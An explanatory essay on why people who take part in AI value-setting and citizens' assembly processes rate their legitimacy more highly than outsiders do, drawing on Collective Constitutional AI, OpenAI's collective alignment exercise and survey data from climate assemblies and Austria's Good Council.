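# Why participants and outsiders judge the legitimacy of AI value-setting processes differently

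## What does it mean to call an AI value-setting process legitimate?

An AI value-setting process is any procedure that decides which values or rules a developer trains its model to follow. The developer's employees do most of this work, but some companies have also asked the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults for rules that an AI chatbot should obey, then trained a language model for research on the rules that won the widest agreement. If a company used this method for a commercial chatbot, about a thousand people would have a say in the rules of a product that millions use.

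The thousand people who take part may come away satisfied. People often use the word "legitimate" without distinguishing whether the millions who did not take part would accept the result from whether they should. Most of the evidence on how people judge such processes comes from political science and from research on courts, policing and workplaces, and very little comes from research on AI.

### How written values reach a model

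A constitution, or model specification, is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls it the Model Spec.

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which answers are better, and uses the written values at this stage. In Constitutional AI, the method Huang and colleagues used, the model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle from the list, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developer uses a large number of these picks to reward the model for answers like the ones picked.

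In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that also explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to generate training material, including conversations where the document is relevant, answers in line with it and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic treats the text as "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, so all other training should be consistent with it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a looser process, in which staff train models towards the Model Spec and test them against it, but the text does not determine how they produce the behaviour.

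Both companies admit that their models depart from the text. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a new version, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and can never cover every situation. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers in other situations. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its constitution. Even unanimous public agreement on a constitution would therefore not amount to agreement on how the model behaves with users.

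The public can take part early or late in this chain. People could choose the topics, though developers have mostly made that choice themselves. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 opening statements as examples of suitable rules, and OpenAI selected the test prompts in advance for *Collective alignment* (2025). People can also propose rules and vote on one another's proposals, as the 1,002 Americans did. Or they can review a model's behaviour, as when OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to each prompt, then derived changes to the Model Spec from the rankings.

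At each of these points, staff make further choices before anything reaches the model. Huang and colleagues discarded statements they considered irrelevant, merged similar ones, decided how much agreement a rule needed, and turned "AI should be respectful" into the instruction quoted above. They acknowledged that such choices could weaken the claim that the result represents public preferences. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and the company did not check the final proposals with participants.

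### Who takes part, and who does not

Much of the relevant political science concerns mini-publics. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public.

The organisers first write to a random sample of residents, often thousands of them, and most don't reply. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, arranged so that the final group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members meet, typically over several days, to hear from experts and interested parties, talk in small groups with trained facilitators, and agree on recommendations for the parliament or agency that commissioned the process, which is usually free to ignore them.

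Participants are the people who took part in the process. Outsiders are people who did not take part but are affected by the process or were asked about it. Researchers also call them "non-participants" or the "maxi-public". Unselected volunteers are outsiders who accepted the invitation but lost the final lottery. They were as willing to give up their time as the participants, which makes them a better comparison group than the general public, many of whom have never heard of the process.

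The two AI exercises were not mini-publics in this full sense. Huang and colleagues recruited through a survey company and matched their sample to the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but the participants wrote and voted on statements online, without hearing experts or talking in groups. OpenAI's participants ranked answers without weighing one principle against another. The entry conditions differed too. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data, and OpenAI required participants to read English. People who didn't meet an exercise's condition had no chance of being selected for it, but may still be affected by the resulting model.

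Findings about citizens' assemblies therefore apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for outsiders, because people outside a national assembly at least share a government with its members, whereas a chatbot's users may share only the product with the people consulted.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a process had the right to decide and decided fairly, and surveys can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the process actually had that right, regardless of what people believe. Judging it requires an argument about who is entitled to decide, and on what terms.

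A process can seem legitimate to its participants without being legitimate. Suppose a developer invites a thousand people to give their views, listens politely, and then keeps the rules it had already written. If nobody finds out, the participants may rate the process highly. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of three decades of research on fair procedure, MacCoun (2005) warned that because people care so much about having a voice and being treated with respect, an authority can exploit them by providing both and little else.

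People can also think a legitimate process is illegitimate. Suppose an elected parliament lawfully hands a question to a fairly drawn assembly, gives it balanced information and promises to act on the answer. Residents who believe a false rumour that the organisers hand-picked the members will think the assembly is illegitimate. This is a serious political problem, but the assembly still has a valid mandate.

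Writing about AI easily mixes the two senses of legitimacy. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that AI should follow principles that are "widely held to be fair", and that these should be found through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. Opinion research can measure how widely people hold a principle to be fair, but whether a process gave someone an arbitrary advantage depends on the process itself, and people can be wrong about it. Huang and colleagues present their method as a possible step towards a fair process because every participant could speak and vote equally. That equality extended only to the 1,002 participants. OpenAI named greater legitimacy as a key goal of its exercise but did not define the word. It said it was worried that people may find automated steps in the process hard to interpret, which could concern legitimacy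 in either sense.

(Whether outsiders *ought* to defer to a mini-public is a further dispute among political theorists, and high ratings from participants do not resolve it.)

### What surveys measure

Researchers have no single gauge of perceived legitimacy. They ask about several related things, with questions along these lines:

| Measure | Example of a question | What a favourable answer leaves open |
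|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | How fair was the way the organisers reached this decision? | Whether the person will go along with the decision |
| Decision acceptance | Would you go along with this decision even if you opposed it? | Whether the person thinks the process fair, or simply does not care |
| General support | Should governments use citizens' assemblies more often? | Whether the person approves of any particular assembly |
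| Trust | How far do you trust the members, or the organisers? | Whether the process earned the trust or the person already had it |

Studies of legal and political authorities in MacCoun's review show why the answers should be kept separate. Using a 1987 US national survey, the political scientist James Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between judging procedures fair and judging the institution legitimate, and one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Tom Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that this is what we should expect if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, since 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. They may well be right about the mechanism, but in that survey, knowing whether people thought the procedures were fair would still have told us almost nothing about whether they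 accepted the policy.

Acceptance is also a poor guide to behaviour. When Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts, trust in the authorities' motives predicted acceptance of the outcome fairly well, with a standardised coefficient of 0.46 (zero would mean no association), and fair treatment did so at 0.32. Both predicted compliance less well, at 0.12 and 0.06. Tyler and Huo attributed this to people also complying out of fear of punishment. Chatbot users probably also have reasons other than acceptance to keep using a model, such as their employer having bought it or the alternatives being no better, so usage figures are weak evidence that they accept its values.

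Outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision matches what the person wanted, complicates all of these measures. People who got the rule they wanted may accept it only because they agree with it, so the answers of people who didn't are more informative. Scenario experiments can separate the effects of process and outcome. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a decision process, then ask them to rate it. Because the assignment is random, differences in the ratings can be attributed to the descriptions. But respondents are judging a paragraph, often about an invented case, and have little at stake.

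### Why people accept decisions they dislike

The main theory behind this research is that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair. It goes back to the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker had American students consider disputes and different ways of settling them. They distinguished decision control, which is power over the final outcome, from process control, which is power over which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Two parties who bargain have both. A litigant whose lawyer argues before a judge has only process control, and a litigant before an investigating judge who gathers the evidence has, in the pure case, neither. Disputants rated procedures that gave them process control as fairer, even when someone else made the decision.

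Later researchers called this "voice". *Procedural Justice*, by Bobocel and Gosse, reports that researchers have repeatedly replicated the finding that giving people input into a decision makes them see it as fairer and accept it more willingly, even when they dislike the result. Researchers agree less on why. Thibaut and Walker thought that people value voice because it improves their chances of a good outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that this explanation was incomplete, because people take procedures as a sign of their standing in the group. On this view, a neutral and trustworthy authority that treats people with respect confirms their standing, and being heard has value even to someone who cannot change the decision.

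Lind and three co-authors studied litigants with real money at stake, who had gone through arbitration in federal courts in nine US states and could accept the award or reject it and go to trial. MacCoun reports that their decision to accept was more closely tied to how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20).

Fair procedure does less to reconcile people to a decision that violates a strong moral conviction. In work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. Rules about what a chatbot may say on abortion or religion could well violate such convictions for some users. Fair procedure also has less effect on people who identify weakly with the larger group the authority belongs to, and it is not obvious what larger group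 a Kenyan user and an American developer would share.

The founding studies of procedural justice dealt with people who were, or imagined themselves to be, directly involved in a case, such as litigants, defendants and drivers stopped by the police. They could judge the process by whether they had a chance to speak and how they were treated. Outsiders to a citizens' assembly and ordinary chatbot users have no such experience to draw on. Tyler and others have also found links between perceived fairness and acceptance for more distant authorities, such as the US Supreme Court, though much of that evidence is correlational. The theory gives reason to expect that outsiders will more readily accept a process they believe is fair, but it is much less clear what would lead them to believe that.

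## How far apart are participants' and outsiders' judgements?

To measure the difference, researchers need to ask participants and outsiders the same question about the same process at roughly the same time. Instead, they usually survey an assembly's members repeatedly and survey the public rarely, with different questions, or not at all. The best comparisons come from two national climate assemblies, in Scotland and France. All of this evidence is about political assemblies, not AI.

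### Scotland's Climate Assembly

A 2019 law required Scottish ministers to set up a citizens' assembly on climate change. The organisers chose 106 members by lot to mirror the population and its views on the climate, and the members met online over seven weekends between November 2020 and March 2021. They produced 16 goals and 81 recommendations, including cheaper or free public transport and a carbon tax. The assembly's report went to the Scottish Parliament in June 2021. From 29 July to 14 August, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,917 adults in Scotland. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, by government researchers working with an academic from Newcastle University, compares this poll with surveys of the members.

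The figures for members' and the public's support measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. After the seventh weekend, 87% of the members who answered a survey supported all or most of the goals. In the Deltapoll survey of the public, about seven in ten people supported each goal, on average across the 16 goals.

Suppose half the public backed all 16 goals and the other half backed seven. Average support per goal would be 72%, but only 50% of people would back most of the goals. If half the public instead backed eleven goals and the other half backed twelve, average support would still be 72%, but everybody would back most of the goals. We therefore can't measure the gap between participants and the public by subtracting seven in ten from 87%.

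The members also voted on each goal separately, which allows a fairer comparison. Their agreement averaged 91%, compared with 72% for the public. The difference ranged from 14 points, on making Scotland as self-sufficient as possible, to 25 points, on making most existing homes net zero by 2030. But Deltapoll had simplified the wording of the goals, and its respondents could answer "neither support nor oppose" or "don't know", so many of those who didn't support a goal didn't oppose it either.

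Both groups were asked about the recommendations in the same form. Among members, 22% supported all of them and 65% supported most, again a total of 87%. Among the public, 14% supported all and 50% supported most, a total of 64%. The 23-point gap is the best single estimate of how much more the members liked the assembly's output.

The gap may be somewhat overstated, because only 69 of the 106 members answered that survey, and the 87% amounts to about 60 people. If none of the 37 others had supported most of the recommendations, the figure for the whole assembly would be 57%, which is lower than the public's. That is very unlikely, because 68 of the 81 recommendations won at least 80% of the members' votes. But the votes may also overstate support. The members had split into groups by topic for three weekends, and the Scottish Government researchers suspect that some were reluctant to vote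 down what another group had worked on.

Liking the recommendations is also different from thinking that the process was legitimate. The closest thing to a shared question about process was a set of statements about citizens' assemblies in general. After the seventh weekend, 91% of members agreed that such assemblies are a good way of involving people in making recommendations, compared with 63% of the public. Members were also more likely to agree that the government should invest more in assemblies (83% compared with 61%), and less likely to agree that assemblies are just an opportunity for governments to defend choices they have already made (16% compared with 41%).

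These gaps run from 22 to 28 points, but they depend a good deal on which poll stands in for the public. A survey of 1,539 people in March 2021, carried out for a different Scottish assembly, included the same statements. Only 30% of its respondents took the cynical view of assemblies, which would shrink that gap from 25 points to 14. Only 52% wanted more investment, which would widen that one from 22 points to 31. (Most of the difference in enthusiasm also predates the assembly, since 82% of members already thought assemblies a good way of involving people before the first weekend.)

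Some members were unhappy too. Nine of those who answered the survey supported only a few of the recommendations. Six of the nine denied that the assembly had developed its recommendations fairly, seven denied that the information had been balanced, and one member wrote that the process "was rigged from the start". When the members met again in February 2022 to discuss the government's response, the share who took the cynical view of assemblies had risen to 25%, though only 51 people answered.

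In the Deltapoll survey, 21% said they had heard of the assembly, but a similar share claimed to have heard of made-up initiatives that Deltapoll had also listed, so the 21% is almost useless as a measure of awareness. When asked how much they knew about the assembly, half said they knew nothing, 14% a little, and 13% a fair amount or a lot. Most of the people who supported the recommendations must have been reacting to a list that the pollster had just shown them. They probably answered honestly about the recommendations, but few of them can have been judging the assembly itself.

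### The French Convention for Climate

The French gap is more than twice as wide. President Macron's government set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests, and about 150 residents chosen by lot took part. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021), in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, compared the members' answers with those of two samples of the public, each of about a thousand people, surveyed in spring and autumn 2020. Among the members, 87% were confident that randomly selected citizens can deliberate productively on complex policy issues, compared with about three in ten of the public.

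The gap of nearly 60 points is weaker evidence of outsiders' disapproval than it appears, for two reasons. The members were in effect rating themselves, and they answered on 4 October 2019, the first day of the first session. Their 87% therefore reflects what they expected of a process they had agreed to join, while the public answered at least six months later. Fabre and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the gap comes from volunteers who already favoured choosing citizens by lot, or from wishful thinking.

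The public still viewed the Convention itself unfavourably. Among people who had heard of it, 58% agreed with more negative statements about it than positive ones, and another 10% agreed with equal numbers of each. Much of the criticism was that the government had staged the Convention for show, and this criticism grew as it became clear that the government would not adopt the proposals unchanged. In the autumn survey, 49% of those who had heard of the Convention thought its members did not represent the French people. Two thirds of that group thought it had too many environmentalists or government supporters.

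Fabre and colleagues found the members broadly representative, though more trusting of other people and, at the start, somewhat keener on climate policies than the general population. So the sceptics were partly right about the environmentalists, but less so than they believed.

Yet a majority of the same public supported every Convention proposal that Fabre and colleagues tested, except a lower speed limit on motorways. Half the public also supported letting an assembly of 150 citizens chosen by lot veto laws passed by Parliament, and fewer than three in ten opposed it. People who doubt that random citizens can deliberate well might still want them as a check on politicians, whom they may trust even less. Whether the French public considered such assemblies legitimate therefore depends heavily on which of these questions we use to measure legitimacy.

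The Convention was far better known than the Scottish assembly. The share who had heard of it rose from 69% in spring to 81% in autumn, after it had published its proposals, and the share who said they knew very or fairly well what it was rose from 22% to 42%. But when Fabre and colleagues asked people who had heard of it to describe it in their own words, only 7% in spring and 10% in autumn showed good knowledge, even though mentioning 150 randomly selected citizens and 149 proposals was enough to qualify. Many of the people who called the Convention unrepresentative probably could not have said how it chose its members.

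### Climate Assembly UK and Westminster

Other well-known assemblies have figures for members or for the public, but none from a question put to both. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, in which 108 people met over six weekends between January and May 2020. *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) reports three surveys of the population, taken at the assembly's start, at its end and at the launch of its report in September. Respondents rated their knowledge of the assembly from 0 (nothing) to 10. Each time, between 37% and 42% chose 0, and about 84% had not engaged with the assembly in any way, even by seeing something about it on television.

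Lack of press attention doesn't explain this very well. No earlier UK assembly had received more media coverage, and 960 items mentioned it in the seven days around the report's launch. People became slightly better at picking out a correct description of what the assembly was for, but their self-rated knowledge showed no statistically significant change.

Elstub and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people trust the process when they are informed about it. Judging by the survey wording, I would make a weaker claim. Most respondents knew so little that the pollsters first described a citizens' assembly to them as a group of people "brought together to discuss an issue" who then reach a conclusion about what should happen.

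The description left out the lottery, the expert speakers and the facilitators. Respondents then rated how far they favoured the assembly doing various jobs. The most common rating for identifying the challenges facing the UK was the top of the scale, but only 23% to 31% chose it. Someone can favour a group of citizens suggesting ways to cut emissions without having a view on whether this particular group was fairly chosen or whether its suggestions should prevail.

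The members' opinions are better documented. Elstub, Carrick and Allan, in *After Climate Assembly UK*, followed them until September 2022, when 62 of the 108 were still responding. Between 89% and 94% agreed that governments and others should use citizens' assemblies more often, and this did not change after the assembly ended. But the share who thought the assembly would influence government policy a lot or quite a lot fell from 42% at its end to 14% by September 2022. Members can evidently think highly of the method while expecting little from the people who receive its results, so a single rating of "the process" may conceal two different opinions.

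For Westminster, in central London, there are no figures for outsiders at all. The council's climate assembly had 47 members, who met over four days in June and July 2023. According to Involve, the charity that designed and ran it, the share of members who trusted the council to act on their recommendations rose from 52% to 73%, and the share who felt that the council listened to them rose from 27% to 63%. (In the summary of Involve's *Westminster Citizens’ Climate Assembly* (2023), the 27% and 63% belong to a question about influencing the council's decisions. The detailed results give a rise of 25 points for influence and 36 for being listened to, so the summary seems to have the wrong label.)

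These changes are large, but the group was small. Forty-five members answered the first survey and 41 the second, and some skipped questions. After four days of close contact with council staff, more than a quarter still did not say they trusted the council to act. Involve also says knowledge of the assembly was high across the city, but cites no survey of residents. Given the result of the far bigger publicity effort for Climate Assembly UK, that claim is hard to believe without a survey.

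### Support for assemblies in general

Some surveys ask about the idea of citizens' assemblies rather than a particular assembly. For *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 15,000 adults in 15 Western European countries in March and early April 2020. Respondents rated the idea of having citizens chosen by lot ("sortition") make decisions instead of politicians, from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). Support was not particularly high, and King's College London, the university of one of the researchers, announced the result under the headline *Study finds Europeans are not ready for citizens' assemblies*.

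That title claims more than the question supports, because the question described an assembly that would replace politicians, and most real assemblies only advise. Pilet and colleagues chose the more radical version because they feared that people would approve of an advisory assembly simply because it seemed harmless. They note that earlier studies found more support for advisory assemblies. The Scottish polls show the same pattern. In the Deltapoll survey, 63% thought assemblies were a good way of making recommendations, but only 45% wanted to give them the power to make decisions. In the March 2021 survey, only 27% wanted to give them that power.

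Only 5% of respondents in the 15 countries answered "don't know", although many had presumably just learned about such assemblies from the two sentences above the question. People will readily rate an institution they have never thought about, but their ratings don't show how firmly they hold those opinions.

The table sets out the main results. Only the Scottish and French rows compare members and the public on the same question.

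| Case | Who was asked, and when | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 69 members, after the seventh weekend (March 2021); 1,917 adults, July–August 2021 | Do you support all or most of the recommendations? | Members 87%, public 64% |
| Scotland | The same two groups | Are assemblies a good way of involving people in making recommendations? | Members 91%, public 63% |
| Scotland | The same two groups | Are assemblies just a chance for governments to defend choices already made? | Members 16%, public 41% |
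| France | Members, October 2019; about 2,000 people in two surveys, 2020 | Can randomly selected citizens deliberate productively on complex issues? | Members 87%, public about 30% |
| Climate Assembly UK | Members, from the assembly's end to September 2022 | Should there be more use of citizens' assemblies? | 89–94% agreed |
| Climate Assembly UK | The public, January, May and September 2020 | How much do you know about the assembly? | 37–42% knew nothing |
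| Westminster | 45 members before and 41 after, 2023 | Do you trust the council to act on the recommendations? | 52% before, 73% after |
| 15 countries | More than 15,000 adults, March–April 2020 | Should randomly selected citizens decide instead of politicians? | Support not particularly high |

### Rejection, indifference or ignorance?

Outsiders who don't share the members' enthusiasm may have looked at the process and disapproved of it, may know about it and not care, or may not know it took place. Any of these can lead to a low approval rating, and an organiser would need to respond to each differently.

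Ignorance is by far the best documented. Most people in the UK and Scotland knew little or nothing about the assemblies. In France, most people recognised the Convention's name, but few could describe it. Asking people whether they have heard of an assembly overstates what they know, as the made-up initiatives in Scotland and the written answers in France both show.

An Irish poll used a better approach. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had discussed abortion before the country voted in May 2018 on repealing its constitutional ban. In its exit poll, the national broadcaster, RTÉ (2018), asked voters whether they had heard of the assembly and tested them with statements about it, some of them false, such as that only supporters of repeal had taken part. Voters who were aware of the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal. The assembly may have persuaded them, but people who follow politics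 closely enough to know about it could well have differed from other voters anyway.

In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) systematically reviewed 60 studies of assemblies and other mini-publics, published between 1999 and 2018. They looked for lasting effects on participants and for any effects on people who did not take part, such as changes in knowledge, opinions, political behaviour or trust. They found some consistent signs that mini-publics can have discernible effects on outsiders, but the evidence for most effects was tentative or mixed because there were still so few studies.

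The review therefore supports the claim that a mini-public can affect people who didn't take part, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how large the effect usually is. It also doesn't measure the gap between participants' and outsiders' judgements. An assembly could raise outsiders' trust a little and still leave them far less convinced than its members. Van der Does and Jacquet's review stops at 2018, so it includes none of the climate assemblies described above.

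Outright rejection is clearest in France, where most people with an opinion on the Convention leaned against it. In Scotland it was a minority view, but a sizeable one if we count the 30% to 41% who thought assemblies merely help governments defend their choices. Scots who supported few or none of the recommendations mostly considered climate change an immediate and urgent problem, as did the population at large, so hostility to the subject does not explain their view. These Scots tended to vote Conservative, have lower household incomes, and be over 65 or under 25, but the Scottish Government researchers could not say why they disagreed with the recommendations.

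Rejection and ignorance also overlap. A French respondent may reject the Convention because they wrongly believe the government packed it with its supporters. Better information might change that person's mind, but it would do less to persuade someone who understands how the lottery works and thinks that only elected politicians should decide.

Indifference is the hardest to detect in these figures because the surveys measured agreement and knowledge but barely measured how much people cared. About a quarter of the Scottish public had no view on whether the assembly had addressed the right question, and in the first Climate Assembly UK survey the most common answer on whether the assembly should propose policies was the midpoint of the scale. Both results may suggest indifference, but they could equally reflect ignorance. Some opinions were evidently loosely held. In the March 2021 Scottish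 survey, 63% wanted to change the economic model fundamentally to tackle climate change, and 55% thought it right to keep growing the economy indefinitely.

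## Does taking part create trust, or do trusting people take part?

Members of the Scottish and French climate assemblies thought far better of assemblies than the public did. Taking part may have improved their opinion. But most people turn down an invitation, so the members may have been more favourable from the start.

If taking part in an assembly persuades people, organisers could hope to win over more of the public by giving more people some version of the experience. If assemblies mainly attract people who already like the idea, we can infer little from members' ratings about how anyone else would react. The evidence again comes from political science, not AI, and the most useful studies are from Brussels, Lisbon and an Austrian assembly that gave away an heiress's fortune.

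### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose we could ask each person to rate a process from 0 to 10 in two versions of the world. Y(1) is their rating if they take part and Y(0) is their rating if they don't. D is 1 for people who did take part and 0 for everyone else, and E stands for an average, so E[Y(1)|D=1] is the average rating participants give after taking part. We can then write the gap between participants and outsiders as

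E[Y(1)|D=1] − E[Y(0)|D=0] = (E[Y(1)|D=1] − E[Y(0)|D=1]) + (E[Y(0)|D=1] − E[Y(0)|D=0])

The first bracket on the right is the effect of taking part, meaning how much higher participants rate the process than they would have from outside. The second is selection, meaning how much higher participants would have rated it, had they not taken part, than the actual outsiders do. The equation always holds because E[Y(0)|D=1] cancels out. That is also the only term nobody can observe, because it is the average rating participants would have given if they had not taken part.

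Suppose an assembly's members rate it 8 on average, and outsiders rate it 5. If the members would have rated it 7 without taking part, then taking part raised their rating by 1 point, and selection accounts for the other 2 points of the gap. If they would have rated it 5, taking part accounts for all 3 points. A survey of members and outsiders would produce the same figures in both cases.

Members who drop out or skip the exit survey distort the result further. Suppose 70 of the 100 members answer, with an average of 8.6, and the other 30 would have averaged 6.6. The true average is still 8 (0.7 × 8.6 + 0.3 × 6.6), but the survey average is 8.6, so the gap appears to be 3.6 points. Of these, 1 comes from taking part, 2 from selection and 0.6 from the missing answers. Even a researcher who knew that the members would have given a 7 from outside would estimate the effect of taking part at 1.6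 points instead of 1. If the more contented members are the ones who don't answer, the survey understates the effect.

Surveys taken at or before the start of an assembly give a rough estimate of how much of the gap between members and the public comes from who joins and how much comes from taking part. In Scotland, the two groups differed by 28 points on whether assemblies are a good way of involving people, and 19 of those points were there before the first weekend. The French members were surveyed on their first day, so their whole gap with the public was there from the start. The estimate is rough because members already knew they had won a place, which may have improved their opinion of the process, and because a later rise can come from outside events or from different members answering the second survey.

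### Who accepts an invitation

Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, collected acceptance rates from earlier mini-publics. They range from about 1% for two American events to about 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament, although organisers calculate these rates in very different ways. The citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario had rates between 5.7% and 7.4%.

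Jacquet studied three Belgian mini-publics with acceptance rates of about 3%. For one, in the small municipality of Grez-Doiceau, volunteers rang 115 randomly chosen phone numbers, and three people recruited this way turned up. The other 44 participants came through friends, family and advertising.

To find out why people declined, Jacquet held in-depth interviews, 34 of them according to Equality by Lot (2017), a blog about selection by lot. He found six kinds of reason. Some people put their private lives first, felt they were not competent in politics, avoided public meetings, or had other commitments on the day. Others felt alienated from politics or thought the mini-public would have no impact on the political system.

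These reasons affect the gap differently. Someone who has to work on Saturday may think as highly of the process as any member, while someone who expects it to achieve nothing has already judged it unfavourably and will never fill in an exit survey. We can't tell from the interviews how common each reason is. But Jacquet also describes an American experiment in which people with little or no interest in such events chose their reasons from a list. One of their four most common choices was that the event would not lead to a binding decision.

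The Good Council for Redistribution, in Austria, has unusually detailed figures on who accepts invitations to take part. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn had 50 residents meet over six weekends to discuss the distribution of wealth and decide who should get €25 million of her inheritance. Members received €1,200 per weekend. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 1,424 of the 10,000 people invited (14%) signed up, when the organisers could have expected about 5%.

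Even with this pay, the volunteers were far from representative of Austria's population. University graduates' share of the volunteers was 2.3 times their share of the population. The ratio was 0.4 for people with only compulsory schooling and about half for people who thought Austria's distribution of wealth was fair. The pay may still have made the group more representative, because unemployed people and those less interested in politics were more motivated by money.

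Organisers can correct for such differences in the final lottery, but only for the traits they have asked about. The Good Council's lottery balanced 35 categories, including views on whether the distribution of wealth was fair, and the council's members differed from the population by an average of 1.5 percentage points per category. According to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*, Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not balance its membership this way, and its members were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education.

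Psychological traits are harder to balance. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports a large field experiment on another Austrian assembly. Under standard invitation rules, participants differed from the population in their "locus of control", the extent to which people think their own actions, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. Few organisers would think to set a quota for this trait, yet it could easily affect whether someone expects an assembly to achieve anything.

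Consultations about AI probably have similar problems. When Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, they may have excluded some who avoid the technology because they distrust it.

### The Brussels mobility panel

Nobody can observe how participants would have rated the process if they had not taken part, so researchers need to compare them with similar outsiders. Volunteers who were not selected are the best candidates, because only the final lottery kept them out. If everyone in that lottery had the same chance, the winners and losers would be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as trust. The losers' ratings would then be a good estimate of how the winners would have rated the process as outsiders.

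In a real lottery with quotas, volunteers can have different chances of getting a place. If few people without a degree volunteer, each of them has a much better chance than a graduate does. Graduates then make up a much larger share of the losers than of the winners, and researchers have to adjust for this before comparing the two groups.

In 2017 the parliament of the Brussels region set up a citizens' panel on mobility. The parliament's president wrote to 8,000 randomly chosen residents, and 377 of them, about 5%, were willing to take part. The organisers drew about 40 members by lot, balancing traits such as age, sex, education and usual means of transport. The panel met on two mornings in October and two full days in November. It heard from experts, held discussions with the help of trained facilitators and sent its recommendations to the parliament, where a special committee backed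 them.

In *Coupling mini- and maxi-public*, Devillers, Reuchamps and Vrydagh surveyed the 336 volunteers who were not on the panel. They ran the survey in June 2018, seven months after the last meeting, and 209 people answered.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Chose the middle option or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, my feelings about the panel are positive | 59% | 6% | 35% |
| The members accurately represent the diversity of the Brussels population | 40% | 9% | 52% |
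| The members have as much legitimacy as elected representatives to express views on mobility | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The members focused on their own interests rather than the common good | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| The members came to defend their own opinions and did not listen to others | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| I totally agree with the recommendations | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| The recommendations should become law | 53% | 11% | 37% |
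| I followed the panel's work closely | 29% | 51% | 20% |

The volunteers liked the panel in general but had a fairly low opinion of how its members behaved. Few of them can have known much about that behavior, since most had not followed the panel closely and 62% had not read its final report. They were probably drawing on what they believe about people who argue over traffic and parking. Devillers and colleagues warn that the answers may reflect feelings more than careful assessment.

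This result is striking because these people had good reason to be interested. The president of the parliament had written to them, they had offered to give up several days, and nearly three quarters wanted more panels like this one. If even they mostly ignored the panel after losing the draw, simply inviting more people is unlikely to create an attentive public.

Devillers and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between whether volunteers followed the results or read the report and whether they viewed the process positively. Only 64 respondents had read the report, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. Still, it does not support the idea that people come to approve of a panel once they know more about it.

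We can't use the Brussels survey to measure how much of the gap comes from selection, because it has no matching answers from the panel's members or the general public. A simple comparison with the members would have been misleading anyway, since 88% of the respondents had higher education, compared with 15 of the 40 members. But if most members came away believing that their colleagues had listened and cared about the common good, selection would be a poor explanation, because many people who were just as willing to take part believed the opposite.

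Disappointment can also distort this kind of comparison. Volunteers who lose the draw may view the process less favorably, or be less inclined to follow it, as Devillers and colleagues suggest may have happened in Brussels. In the invented example, suppose disappointment lowers the losers' average rating from 7 to 6.5. Taking part would then appear to raise ratings by 1.5 points, but half a point of that would come from the losers' disappointment.

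In Brussels, 74% of respondents said they would accept another invitation and 3% said they would not, which suggests that few were resentful. The most disappointed may be among the 127 who did not answer. Researchers can guard against this by surveying volunteers before and after the draw.

### What taking part changes

*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compares council members, unselected volunteers and the general population, all surveyed at the same time. It separates the two effects almost exactly as described above. The difference between members and unselected volunteers gives the effect of taking part, and the difference between unselected volunteers and the population gives the effect of selection. The table shows the estimates, with each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

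| Outcome | Effect of taking part | Selection | Members compared with the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what share of wealth the richest 1% own | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Wanting a more equal distribution of wealth | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Supporting taxes on wealth and inheritance | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Agreeing with the most popular tax design in one's group | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Political efficacy (feeling able to understand and influence politics) | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
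| Political participation (petitions, demonstrations and so on) | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

(The two parts don't add up exactly to the last column, because Disslbacher and colleagues estimated each comparison separately and adjusted for background traits each time. The discrepancy is largest for wanting a more equal distribution.)

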